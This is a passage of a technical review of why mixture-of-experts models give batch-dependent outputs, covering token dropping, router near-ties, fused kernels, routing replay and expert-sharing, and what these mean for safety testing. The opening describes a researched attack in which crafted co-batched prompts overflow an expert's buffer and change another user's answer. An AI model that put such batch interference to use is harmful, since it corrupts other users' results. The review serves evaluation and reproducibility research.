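The target prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". Before the attack, the model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%. The researchers controlled the other seven prompts and always placed the target last. They found text for those prompts that filled one expert's buffer, so a token in the target prompt lost its place there. This changed the computation in later layers, and "1" became the most likely answer, although the target prompt had not changed.

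They then placed the same seven prompts next to two other sums. The model still answered "2+2=" correctly, but its answer to "4+4=" changed from 8 to 4.

The attack worked at capacity factors of 0.8 and 1.6 but failed at 2 and above. It also failed when the target came first in the batch, when the server shuffled the order of the requests, and on Mixtral's default code, which has no capacity limit. A real attacker would rarely control both everyone else's requests and the order of the batch. The researchers say it is unclear whether such attacks are a practical risk, and they expect a capacity limit this tight to damage longer answers even without an attacker.

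Losing a place with one expert can change the next token when the model is unsure, which matters to anyone trying to repeat an evaluation. In this experiment, "2" started with a lead of only about six percentage points over "1". We can't estimate from the result how often ordinary traffic has this effect, because the researchers searched for prompts that would cause it. The experiment also didn't involve any refusals, and the model it used, a base model without instruction training, would be a poor choice for studying them.

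### Which models still drop tokens?

Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many mixture-of-experts models were trained and deployed with finite buffers and routing that depended on batch order. Judging by their published details, recent open models mostly seem to use dropless routing, in which every token reaches the experts chosen for it.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is the clearest source, stating that the model drops no tokens in training or in use. To keep the load even during training, the developers added an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chose experts. After every step, they lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. When serving the model, they balance the load through the way they deploy experts across chips, for instance by running extra copies of the busiest ones.

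DeepSeek-V4 probably works the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the model's inference framework largely follows DeepSeek-V3's, as do any unspecified architectural details. DeepSeek-AI also built batch-invariant kernels, with the stated aim of making a token's output bitwise identical wherever it sits in the batch. Dropping tokens based on their order in the batch would defeat that aim. This is an inference from the design, though, so it is weaker evidence than the explicit statement about DeepSeek-V3.

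The best evidence on serving software comes from Cankaya's tests of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. At a fixed batch size, the contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. This is what we would expect from dropless routing, at least for the mixture-of-experts models and loads tested.

One reason for the change is that the hardware no longer requires equal buffers. Li and colleagues cite MegaBlocks, a set of GPU routines from 2023 that can process a different number of tokens for each expert without padding or dropping. Dropless training is still slower. Mellum2, a recent open model, was trained this way, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that each training step initially took about 15% longer than with a capacity factor of 1.5. The gap narrowed as the router learned to distribute tokens more evenly among the experts.

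This decision seems to make little difference to quality. In short runs, the Mellum2 team found no meaningful difference between capacity factors from 1 to 1.5. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also found that dropless routing and the default performed about equally well in preliminary experiments with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts. These results are averages over a lot of text, and they would look the same if dropping improved many individual answers and worsened others equally. A developer who looks only at average quality would therefore have no reason to notice a reproducibility problem.

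Capacity limits still appear in training. Li and colleagues proposed a new version in October 2026, after the largest DeepSeek-V4 model ran out of memory in their ordinary training setup before completing a single step. Their method keeps the tokens most similar to what the expert responds to, instead of those that come first, and it made training 1.10 to 1.94 times as fast across four large models. A token can still lose its place if its neighbours are a better match.

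They also tried sending rejected tokens to another suitable expert with room to spare. To their surprise, the trained models did worse than when the tokens were dropped. They think the redirected tokens interfere with what the second expert is learning. That would not be a reason to prefer dropping tokens on a server, where the experts are no longer learning. The proposal concerns only training, and an operator can serve a model without a limit even if its developers trained it with one.

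An operator can also add a limit to a model that never had one, as Hayes and colleagues did with Mixtral. Operators have a commercial motive to do so because the busiest expert can delay the whole layer. Readers therefore can't be sure from an open model's technical report how a particular hosting company runs it.

There is little public information about how the leading closed models handle a full expert. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't cover it. Google runs its models on TPUs, and researchers first designed these fixed buffers for those chips, so a limit is plausible. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's routing rules. A tester who can use such a model only through a public service would have to ask the provider whether it ever drops tokens.

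## Can other requests change the choice of experts when no token is dropped?

Even when every expert has room for every token, other requests can change which experts process a token. Rounding can reverse the order of two experts with almost equal scores, which is possible in any mixture-of-experts model on an ordinary server. The routing rule can also depend on the whole batch, but only if a developer or operator chose such a rule. Most of the measurements come from open models, especially Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics and coding, and none of them concerns refusals.

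### A near-tie in the router

Suppose that two experts compete for a token's last free place. Expert A has a score of 2.101 and expert B has 2.099, so the router margin is 0.002. Between 2 and 4, the numbers that bfloat16 can represent are 1/64 apart, or about 0.0156. The closest ones here are 2.09375 and 2.109375, and both scores round to the lower one:

$$A:\ 2.101 \rightarrow 2.09375, \qquad B:\ 2.099 \rightarrow 2.09375$$

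The software breaks this exact tie by some fixed rule, such as taking the expert with the lower number. Suppose a different batch size changes the order of addition, so that B's score is 2.102 before rounding. That is just above the halfway point of 2.1015625, so B rounds up to 2.109375 while A stays at 2.09375. B then beats A by a full step, although B's unrounded score moved by only a fifth of a step.

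In 32 bits, neighbouring numbers near 2 are about 0.0000002 apart, so the two scores stay distinct, and the order of addition inside the router can hardly affect its choice when the margin is 0.002. However, the router computes its scores from a vector that earlier layers produced, usually in 16 bits. If the batch size has already changed that vector so that its correct scores are 2.100 and 2.102, a 32-bit router will calculate them accurately and pick B.

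An experiment at Nvidia fits this account. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly in FP8, an 8-bit format, and compared its probabilities with those of a 16-bit copy in training. The mismatch was largest when the router also ran in 8 bits. Running the router in bfloat16 reduced the mismatch, but using 32 bits reduced it little further.

Running the whole model in 32 bits doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *MoE Pretraining*, Esther Xin (2026) trained very small models, most with 25 million parameters, several times from the same starting point, changing only how the work was split among processes. That changes the order of addition, much as batch size does on a server. After 16 training steps in 32 bits, 0.06% to 0.10% of routing decisions differed between runs. Nearly all were close calls, and the median margin was 380 to 700 times smaller for decisions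 that changed than for those that didn't.

Xin counted a decision as a near-tie if the margin was less than 1% of the spread of that token's router scores. In two models with the same total size, active size and fraction of experts chosen, 2.7% of decisions were near-ties with 8 experts per layer and 23.3% with 64. This is roughly the expected increase, since eight times as many scores in the same range leave gaps about an eighth as wide, which should make near-ties about eight times as common, or 21.6%. A model with hundreds of experts per layer could have even more. However, Kimi K3 picks only 16 of 896, so its cutoff falls among the highest scores, which are usually further apart than those in the middle. Later in training, most routing decisions differed between runs, but by then the weights had diverged too, which can't happen on a server.

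### How often two engines choose different experts

The most detailed measurements on a full-sized model come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and developers adjust its weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers typically use one program, the inference engine, to write the answers and another, the training engine, to adjust the weights. Both engines hold the same weights and should give the same probabilities.

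In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine SGLang. They then ran the prompts and answers (about 20 million answer tokens) through the training engine Megatron and compared the experts chosen in the two engines for each token in each of the 48 layers.

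The two engines chose different sets of eight experts for a token in about 10% of layers. Since each token passes through 48 layers, 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one of them. On average, about six of a token's 384 expert choices differed. These averages imply that when the engines disagreed in a layer, they usually disagreed about only one or two of the eight experts.

The disagreements were spread unevenly across tokens. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of disagreement, more than 99% of tokens would have been affected, but only 94% were. Digits and mathematical symbols had the most disagreements, and most digits had around 15 each. Ma and colleagues suggest that calculation makes the model's internal vectors change more sharply, which would make routing less stable. If so, the 10% figure may be too high for ordinary conversation.

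They also ran the same text through Megatron twice, and the results differed even then. The paper doesn't give a rate of changed experts for this test. It reports the difference in probabilities as an estimated KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D \approx \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(r_t - 1 - \log r_t\right), \qquad r_t = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(t)}{p_{\text{infer}}(t)}$$

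where *T* is the set of answer tokens. The result is zero if the probabilities always match. Between the two engines it was 0.0015, about what one would get if every token's probability were off by 5.5%. Between the two Megatron passes it was 0.00084, more than half as much. Cankaya's tests of two inference programs had found bit-for-bit agreement at a fixed batch size, so Megatron presumably used some routines in which the order of addition varies, such as atomic adds.

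These experiments didn't measure how often traffic on a single server changes the choice of experts. The rate is probably lower than these figures, because two engines use different kernels throughout, whereas a change in batch size affects only some of them.

### From one changed expert to the rest of the answer

When a token is sent to a different expert, the next layer receives a different vector. That layer's router may then also choose different experts, even where the margin was too large for rounding alone to change the choice. The change also spreads to later tokens in the same request, because attention uses the stored results of earlier tokens.

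The layer-by-layer figures from Ma and colleagues show this accumulation. In the first layer, the engines differed in about 0.02 expert choices per token. The difference grew with depth to 0.21 in the 37th layer, then fell in the last few layers. Small rounding differences also build up from layer to layer, so these figures don't show how much of the growth came from earlier expert changes.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked at what reaches the output. They measured the shift in log-odds between the two engines,

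$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the training and inference engines give to the same token. Most shifts in a mixture-of-experts model were small enough for rounding to explain, but a few were very large. The model's output scores had more of these large changes when the engines disagreed about experts in more layers.

The size of the shift hardly depended on how confident the model was. As with rounding errors, the same shift moves a probability near 50% far more than one near 99%, so a changed expert is most likely to alter the text where two candidate tokens have similar probabilities. Yoon and colleagues forced the last layer to use other experts, and their results suggested the same.

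### Fused kernels in the expert layers

Some of the differences between engines come from code that only mixture-of-experts models need. To save time, inference engines often replace several kernels with one "fused" kernel that doesn't write intermediate results to memory. At the end of an expert layer, a fused kernel may combine the experts' outputs, add up the partial results from several GPUs and rescale the total. It does the same mathematics as the separate kernels but adds the numbers in a different order.

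Fireworks AI, a company that serves open models, reported in a 2026 engineering post that its training software for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave different probabilities from the reference version on Hugging Face. The KL divergence was 0.005 for text tokens and 0.296 for image tokens. When its engineers replaced only the mixture-of-experts blocks with the reference code, both divergences fell to 0.000.

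The cause was a difference in how the two versions added up the outputs of a token's eight experts. The reference code rounds each expert's contribution to 16 bits before adding it, while the company's code kept all eight in 32 bits and rounded once at the end. The company's method is more precise, but two systems must round the same way to agree, so making one more precise can make them agree less. Each layer looked almost perfect when the engineers tested it alone, and the error in image tokens appeared only after about 40 layers.

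This is a vendor's account of its own software, and it compares two implementations rather than two batches. Other requests would matter only if a server switched between such kernels according to batch size. *Detent* found that the batch-dependent settings for the expert layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B all gave identical results. Fused kernels are therefore mainly a reason why two companies serving the same weights can get different answers.

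### Recording and replaying the choices

To remove the routing differences, Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the inference engine had used for each token in each layer. They then made the training engine use the same ones, a technique they call Rollout Routing Replay. The training engine still calculates the experts' weights from its own scores:

$$g_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

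*s* stands for the training engine's router scores, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the inference engine used expert *i* and 0 otherwise. Near-ties no longer matter because the training engine doesn't choose the experts. The table shows the effect on four models, three of which are smaller or older designs than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Tokens per million with probabilities more than a factor of 2 apart: without replay | With replay | KL divergence: without replay | With replay |
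|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 254 | 5.8 | 0.00137 | 0.00070 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 2,250 | 216 | 0.00406 | 0.00117 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 98 | 1.1 | 0.00103 | 0.00050 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 17 | 0.7 | 0.00037 | 0.00019 |

Replay roughly halved the KL divergence in three of the four models and made large disagreements 10 to 90 times rarer in all four. This is good evidence that changes in the choice of experts cause most of the rare, large jumps in probability, while ordinary rounding causes much of the small, widespread noise.

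Replay also made training more stable. In the main experiments, which used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, four of the six runs without replay collapsed within 180 steps, and none of the six with replay did. In one comparison, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 62.2 to 71.8. The score on a software engineering test rose from 31.8% to 38.6%. Replay slowed training by about 3%.

Other developers report mixed results with replay. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stable reinforcement learning that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. In *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, replay cut the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but rewards followed the same course with and without it. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), several of the system's standard recipes use replay, but its reference run for the model GLM-5.2 does not. A routing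 mismatch can clearly ruin training, but it doesn't always.

Replay is of limited use to safety testers because it needs a recording of an earlier run on the same text. It could help an auditor recompute the probabilities behind an existing answer, but a new request has no such recording. NVIDIA's documentation describes its *Router Replay* as a training feature that is off by default.

### When experts choose their tokens

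In the cases so far, each token's own scores determine its experts, and other requests affect the choice only through rounding. Expert-choice routing instead assigns each expert the same fixed number of tokens from the batch, picking those with the highest scores for that expert. A token may therefore get several experts or none.

Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a batch of four, and your token scores 0.6. The expert takes yours if the others score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, but not if they score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. These results would differ even with exact arithmetic.

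Expert-choice routing has a more basic problem in language models. During training, the batch contains whole texts, so whether an expert takes a token can depend on later words, which leaks information about the words the model is supposed to predict. When the model is in use, those later words don't exist yet, so the rule can't work as it did in training. Choosing from a larger batch of many texts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

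Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, replace the competition with a fixed cutoff for each expert. Expert *i* processes token *t* if

$$r_{t,i} > c_i$$

where *r* is the router's score and *c* the cutoff. During training, the software keeps a running average of the score that would just have won a place with that expert in each batch. After training, the cutoff stays fixed. With a cutoff of 0.5, the expert in the example would process your token in both batches, but in the second it would have three tokens to process instead of two. The workload now varies from batch to batch, while each token's treatment depends only on its own score.

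They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. At that size, models with threshold routing predicted text better than models with ordinary top-k routing, which needed 1.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same quality. They could also train a model with expert-choice routing and then run it with fixed cutoffs. This worked well if the experts had chosen from large batches in training, and less well if they had chosen from only about 2,000 tokens.

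Rounding could still cause variation by pushing a score across the cutoff. Sun and colleagues limited expert capacity in their experiments to avoid running out of memory, and a server that kept such a limit could make tokens depend on each other again.

### Reusing experts that are already loaded

Operators can also introduce batch-aware routing into an existing model to save time. The server has to fetch every expert that the batch needs, but once it has loaded an expert for one request, other requests can use it almost for free. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, found that Qwen3-30B-A3B needed an average of 49 experts per layer at each step with up to 16 requests in the batch. Their method reduces that number in two stages:

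1. Each token keeps its few highest-ranked experts, for example three instead of the usual eight.
2. It fills its remaining places with the best-ranked experts that the server is already loading for other tokens.

In the earlier example, a token has two experts and the router's scores are 2.00, 0.50, 1.40 and 1.39. The token always keeps expert 1. If another request needs expert 3, the token gets its usual pair and the output is 7.87, as before. If other requests need expert 4 but not expert 3, the output is 4.37. If no other request needs any expert besides expert 1, the token has only expert 1 and the output is 10. The same prompt can therefore give three different outputs, even with exact arithmetic.

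Keeping three experts per token cut the time spent in expert layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and keeping five cut it by 15% on the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. Average accuracy on tests of mathematics, science and programming stayed close to normal. According to the abstract, neither model had a statistically significant loss, but the larger model's score on one programming test fell from 68.5% to 66.1%, described in the paper as a slight decline.

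When each token used only its own three experts, the larger model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 85.0% to 17.5%, and borrowing experts brought it back to 81.4%. The smaller model's score fell from 80.4% to 51.2% and recovered to 80.0%. On a server with these settings, a request that arrived when no others were active would have no experts to borrow, so a tester who sent prompts one at a time could be testing a much weaker model than users get at busy times. An operator could avoid this by keeping more experts when the batch is small, and Oncescu and colleagues suggest something similar.

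The mix of prompts matters too. Oncescu and colleagues note that similar requests tend to need the same experts, which leaves fewer distinct experts to borrow. A batch of similar test prompts would therefore also differ from ordinary traffic. Padding can have an effect as well. They noticed that the serving software sometimes padded a batch with dummy tokens, which caused it to load experts that no real request needed.

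*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026), mostly from researchers at Amazon Web Services, chooses one set of experts for the whole batch. It adds up each expert's router scores across all tokens and loads the experts with the highest totals, along with each token's highest-scoring expert. Each token then uses its highest-scoring experts from that set. This reduced the number of experts loaded by up to 30% and raised output speed by up to 13%, with accuracy within 1%. The speedup reached 14% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Drafted tokens that the large model rejects would still count in the choice of experts, even though they never appear in an answer.

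*BASE*, by Abbasi and colleagues, sets a strict limit on the number of experts per batch and tries to keep those whose absence would change the output most. It estimates the cost of leaving out expert *u* as

$$D_u = \sum_{t} w_{t,u}^2\, \hat{e}_u(x_t)$$

The sum covers the tokens that the router sent to that expert, *w* is the expert's weight for the token, and *ê* is a quick prediction of the squared size of the expert's output. At moderate limits, *BASE* raised speed by 22% to 60% on three open models and kept average accuracy within 0.4 points of normal on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Because *BASE* ranks experts for the whole batch, a token can lose even its first-choice expert if that expert matters little to the other requests.

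As with token dropping, good average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* and *BASE* tested neither refusals nor resistance to adversarial prompts, and the main claims for *XShare* concern speed and accuracy. A harmful request in a batch of ordinary ones might be more likely to lose the experts it needs, because few of the other requests need them, but this is untested speculation.

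It is also unclear whether any company uses these methods to serve its customers. Oncescu and colleagues built theirs into SGLang for their experiments, and several of them worked at Together AI, which sells access to open models. Amazon has a similar commercial interest, but neither paper is evidence of deployment.

### The mechanisms compared

The table brings these mechanisms together with rounding and token dropping. "Exact arithmetic" means an imaginary chip that never rounds.

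| Mechanism | What the result depends on | Would exact arithmetic remove the variation? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, in any model | Batch size, cached text and choice of kernel | Yes |
| Reversed near-tie in the router | The same, plus the size of the router margin | Yes |
| Fused kernels in expert layers | The serving stack | Yes |
| Token dropping | Other tokens' experts, position in the batch and capacity factor | No |
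| Expert-choice routing | The scores of all other tokens in the batch | No |
| Threshold routing without a capacity limit | The token's own score and a fixed cutoff | Yes, since only rounding near the cutoff can change the choice |
| Reuse of loaded experts (*Opportunistic Expert Activation*, *XShare*, *BASE*) | The number of other requests and the experts they need | No |

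## Do mixture-of-experts models vary more than dense ones?

Published comparisons don't settle whether mixture-of-experts models (also called sparse models) vary more than dense ones. They might, because a router chooses experts for every token in every expert layer, and rounding can reverse some of those choices. The comparisons use open models, most with no more than 30 billion parameters, and mainly test mathematics, science and programming. None compares how often dense and sparse models change a refusal.

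To make the hypothesis precise, take two runs of the same prompt in different batches, and look only at the steps where both runs have produced the same text so far. Let *f* be the share of those steps at which the next token differs. In a dense model, *f* depends on how far rounding moves the logit gap and on how often the gap is small. A sparse model has the same rounding, plus larger jumps when a token gets a different expert. The hypothesis is therefore

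$$f_{\text{sparse}} > f_{\text{dense}}$$

for two models that differ only in their routing. The first changed token comes after about 1/*f* tokens on average, so a higher *f* means that answers diverge both sooner and more often. In the five dense models that Chu and colleagues tested, *f* was between 0.3% and 1.3%, which puts the first change somewhere around token 80 to 330.

One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that a near-tie in the router affects the lowest-scoring of the chosen experts, which has the smallest weight in the sum. In the engine comparison by Ma and colleagues, nearly all tokens had at least one changed expert, but only about 250 in a million had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of 2. Most expert changes have little effect, so whether mixture-of-experts models vary more depends on how much the rest add to the variation from ordinary rounding.

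### One prompt in five batches

The most direct comparison is in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book by Luv Verma. Verma gave one prompt to the dense Qwen3-8B and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero. Each model received the prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. Across these five settings, the dense model gave two different answers and the sparse model gave four. The dense model's answers first differed at token 58, and the sparse model's at token 13.

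This contrast disappeared when Verma repeated the sweep five times.

| Model | Type | Distinct answers, first sweep | Distinct answers, repeated sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | Not tested | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sparse | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | Not tested | 3.8 on average (3 to 4) |

Verma concludes that the sparse models were at least as sensitive to the batch as the dense ones. The table supports this, but Qwen3-30B-A3B only ties with Qwen3-14B, so the evidence for a difference comes only from gpt-oss-20b. That model comes from another developer, and Verma notes that the prompt and the engine path also differed between rows. With a single prompt, the count depends heavily on whether that prompt leads the model to a near-tie between tokens.

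Verma did not log which experts the models used in these sweeps, so the results can't show whether routing caused the extra answers. A separate experiment did log them, but it compared the 16-bit Qwen3-30B-A3B with a compressed copy. The highest-ranked expert changed in 31% of cases, and the set of eight experts changed in about 87%. Compression disturbs a model far more than changing the batch does, so these rates are weak evidence about the effect of batching.

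### Twelve runs, one request at a time

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compare inference engines in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, and their results also show how much each model's score varied within a single engine. They ran every test with twelve random seeds at temperature zero, sending one request at a time. Their checkpoint list confirms that both 30-billion-parameter models are versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is sparse. The other three models are dense.

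The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for two engines, vLLM and LMDeploy. GPQA has 198 difficult science questions, GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Type | vLLM: GPQA | vLLM: GSM8K | vLLM: LiveCodeBench | LMDeploy: GPQA | LMDeploy: GSM8K | LMDeploy: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | Sparse | 2.56 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.47 |
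| Qwen3 30B | Sparse | 1.44 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | Dense | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Dense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fourth test, SimpleQA, is less useful here. GPT-4o-mini graded its answers, and the scores varied even in engines where nothing else did, so the grader probably caused the variation.

The table appears to support the hypothesis. On GPQA in vLLM, the typical variation was about five questions for the sparse reasoning model and one for the dense Qwen3 4B. In LMDeploy, the sparse models varied and the dense ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, did not.

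The DeepSeek model's row of zeros, however, probably means that its computation repeated exactly in all twelve runs. The model writes long chains of reasoning, and Chu and colleagues found that it changed tokens more often than their other four dense models on two of three tests. If its rounding had differed at all between runs, some answers would almost certainly have changed, and probably the scores too. When Pape and colleagues raised the batch size to 4, the same model's GSM8K score in vLLM did vary, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The hypothesis is about how much numerical noise changes a model's output, but the table seems to show mainly which combinations of model and engine had any noise.

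It is still odd that scores varied at all with one request at a time, because a model's computation normally repeats exactly at a fixed batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab argued and Cankaya's tests confirmed. As expected, none of the five models' scores on these three tests varied in SGLang or Ollama.

Prefix caching, which lets one run affect the next, could explain the spread in vLLM without contradicting that account. But SGLang and Ollama also cache by default, and their scores didn't vary. Another possible cause is CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it. Pape and colleagues switched off each feature in turn, which moved vLLM's scores by up to 1.5 points. They tested only dense models this way and didn't report the spread with either feature off, so the cause remains unclear.

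They found a race between threads in LMDeploy. If two tokens have exactly the same score, the engine's choice between them depends on timing. This happens after the model has computed its scores, so the model's computation could still repeat exactly. But dense models go through the same selection step, and their scores didn't vary. Perhaps the expert layers used a kernel whose order of addition changes from run to run, such as one with atomic adds. That would make sparse models noisier in this engine because of its code, not because routing amplifies small errors.

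### Experiments that record the experts

*Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) compares logs of the experts chosen in Moonlight, a sparse model, when prompts were processed in batches and one at a time. The router chose the same set of experts in 94% of cases, counting each token in each layer as one case. Batching therefore changed about 6% of the choices, slightly more than the 5.1% that differed when a single request was processed in increments instead of all at once, another routine change in the order of computation. This is direct evidence that batching changes routing, but it doesn't show how many of the changes affected the generated text.

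*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) traces such changes through to the text in the sparse model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zhu ran the model on a CPU and altered only how the software added up the outputs of a token's six experts. In one example, with the prompt "why the sheep", a small numerical difference in the third layer led the next layer's router to replace expert 225 with expert 143, at a margin of about 0.003. The first four words of the continuation stayed the same, but the fifth changed from "fold" to "pen".

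The model's normal software rounds each expert's contribution to 16 bits but keeps the running total in 32 bits. With that method, all 192 runs with shuffled orders of addition selected the original experts and produced the original text. When Zhu rounded the total to 16 bits after every addition, the experts changed somewhere in all 192 runs. A sparse model's stability can thus depend on one programming decision, the precision of the running total. Zhu had no dense model for comparison and never held the experts fixed to see whether the text would have changed anyway.

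Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, held routing fixed, but under compression rather than batching. Felicio ran compressed copies of OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on fixed texts and counted the positions where the most likely token changed. A second pass forced the routers to use the original model's scores, which restored the original experts and the weights given to their outputs. Any token changes that disappeared in this pass were due to routing.

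With 4-bit compression, routing accounted for only 7% to 15% of the changed tokens, which means free routing multiplied their number by about 1.1 to 1.2. With 8-bit compression, which disturbs the model less, routing accounted for 48% to 66%, and free routing multiplied the number by about 1.9 to 2.9.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Changing the batch should disturb a model even less than 8-bit compression does, so routing might also account for more than half of the changes caused by batching. That is an extrapolation, and Felicio warns that exact ties in the 16-bit router may explain part of the 8-bit result.

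Felicio's work also suggests where an effect of routing would show up. The study measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the total variation

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after the disturbance. Across 19 dense models, the share of changed tokens was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation. For the two sparse models the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.21. A given shift in probabilities therefore changes about as many tokens in either kind of model. If sparse models are less stable, it is because their probabilities move further.

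### What else differs between the models

Even a doubling of *f* would be hard to detect by comparing unrelated models. On GSM8K, Chu and colleagues measured 0.32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86% for Qwen2.5-7B, a ratio of 2.7 between two dense models of similar size. Differences in training, or in how often the leading tokens are nearly tied, can apparently affect *f* as much as routing might.

A dense model could match either Qwen3-30B-A3B's 30 billion total parameters or the about 3 billion it uses per token, but not both, so it is hard to compare the two at equal size. Sparse models also need extra kernels, and Zhu's results show how much the details of those kernels can matter.

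Response length also complicates the comparison. Pape and colleagues allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens per answer and the others 2,048, so the sparse reasoning model had many more opportunities to diverge than Qwen3 4B. Length can't fully explain the difference, since the dense DeepSeek model had the same limit as the sparse reasoning model but showed no spread.

The models in *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2026) also differ in numerical precision. The study compared two sparse models compressed to 4 bits, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, with an uncompressed dense one, Qwen2.5-3B, on simple arithmetic at several temperatures. Accuracy stayed near 30% for Mixtral and near 12% for Qwen, while OLMoE's fell from 5.8% to 3.8% as the temperature rose. Grover attributes the fall to OLMoE not having been instruction-trained, unlike the other two. The study provides little evidence about variation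 at temperature zero, because Grover assumed greedy decoding was deterministic and ran it only once.

Hardware may affect the two kinds of model differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking a provider's answers by recomputing them. When the GPUs could be either A100s or H200s, normal differences between the chips made it hard to tell whether Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had run at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0. The same check worked well for the dense Llama 3.1 8B. When the original run and the recomputation both used H200s, the check worked about equally well for both models. This is consistent with mixture-of-experts models being more sensitive to a change of hardware, but it compares only one model of each kind.

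### A test that could decide the question

Verma ranks comparisons of architectures in four levels by how much they control. At the first and weakest level, both the model and the software change. The second keeps the software, hardware and workload the same. The third also matches the models' family, size, training and tokenizer. At the fourth, the models differ only in the architectural feature being studied. None of the comparisons between dense and sparse models described here gets past the second level.

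A stronger test would start with a dense model and two sparse ones, all trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, attention design and instruction training. One sparse model would match the dense model's active parameters, and the other its total parameters. The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Each model answers several hundred prompts alone, at temperature zero.
2. The tester runs the model again in batches of various sizes, but forces it to follow the recorded answer one token at a time. At each position, the software records the token that the model would have chosen, the logit gap and the experts.
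3. For the sparse models, the tester repeats the second step with the experts and their weights fixed to those from the first.

Forcing the text removes the effect of response length, because an early change can't alter the rest of the answer. Going one token at a time matters because servers may use different kernels to read a whole text at once. The difference between the models then splits into two parts:

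$$f_{\text{free}} - f_{\text{dense}} = (f_{\text{free}} - f_{\text{fixed}}) + (f_{\text{fixed}} - f_{\text{dense}})$$

Here *f*<sub>free</sub> is the sparse model's rate with normal routing and *f*<sub>fixed</sub> is its rate with fixed experts. The first bracket is the effect of routing, and the second covers everything else, such as kernels and more frequent near-ties between tokens. If the three rates were 0.9% (free), 0.6% (fixed) and 0.5% (dense), routing would explain 0.3 of the 0.4 percentage points separating the sparse and dense models.

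The tester should also run identical batches twice, since the spreads in vLLM show that they may not produce identical outputs. With batch-invariant kernels, all the rates should fall to zero. Some prompts should be harmful requests, and the tester should report results separately for the first few tokens of each reply, which often determine whether the model refuses or complies.

The measurements would take fairly little compute. If tokens were independent, about 16,000 per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 0.75%. Changes cluster in certain prompts, so the number needed would be higher. Verma's first sweep covered at most 1,280 tokens per model, all from one prompt.

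Training the matched models is the expensive part. Without them, a tester could still compare free and fixed routing in an existing model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, using different batches in place of Felicio's compression. That would show how much routing adds to the variation in that model, but not whether a similar dense model would vary less.

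## How often does a safety verdict change when only the serving conditions change?

When only the serving conditions change, between 0% and about 6% of automated judges' safety verdicts on small dense models change between runs. The real figure is lower because some of these changes are the judge's errors. None of the open models named in the studies is a mixture of experts, so the results show how rounding affects refusals but not how routing does.

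### Server batches and batch prompts

A server batch keeps requests separate, so the model processes a harmful request without access to another user's recipe request in the same batch. In "batch prompting", by contrast, one user puts several questions into a single prompt, and the model reads them together.

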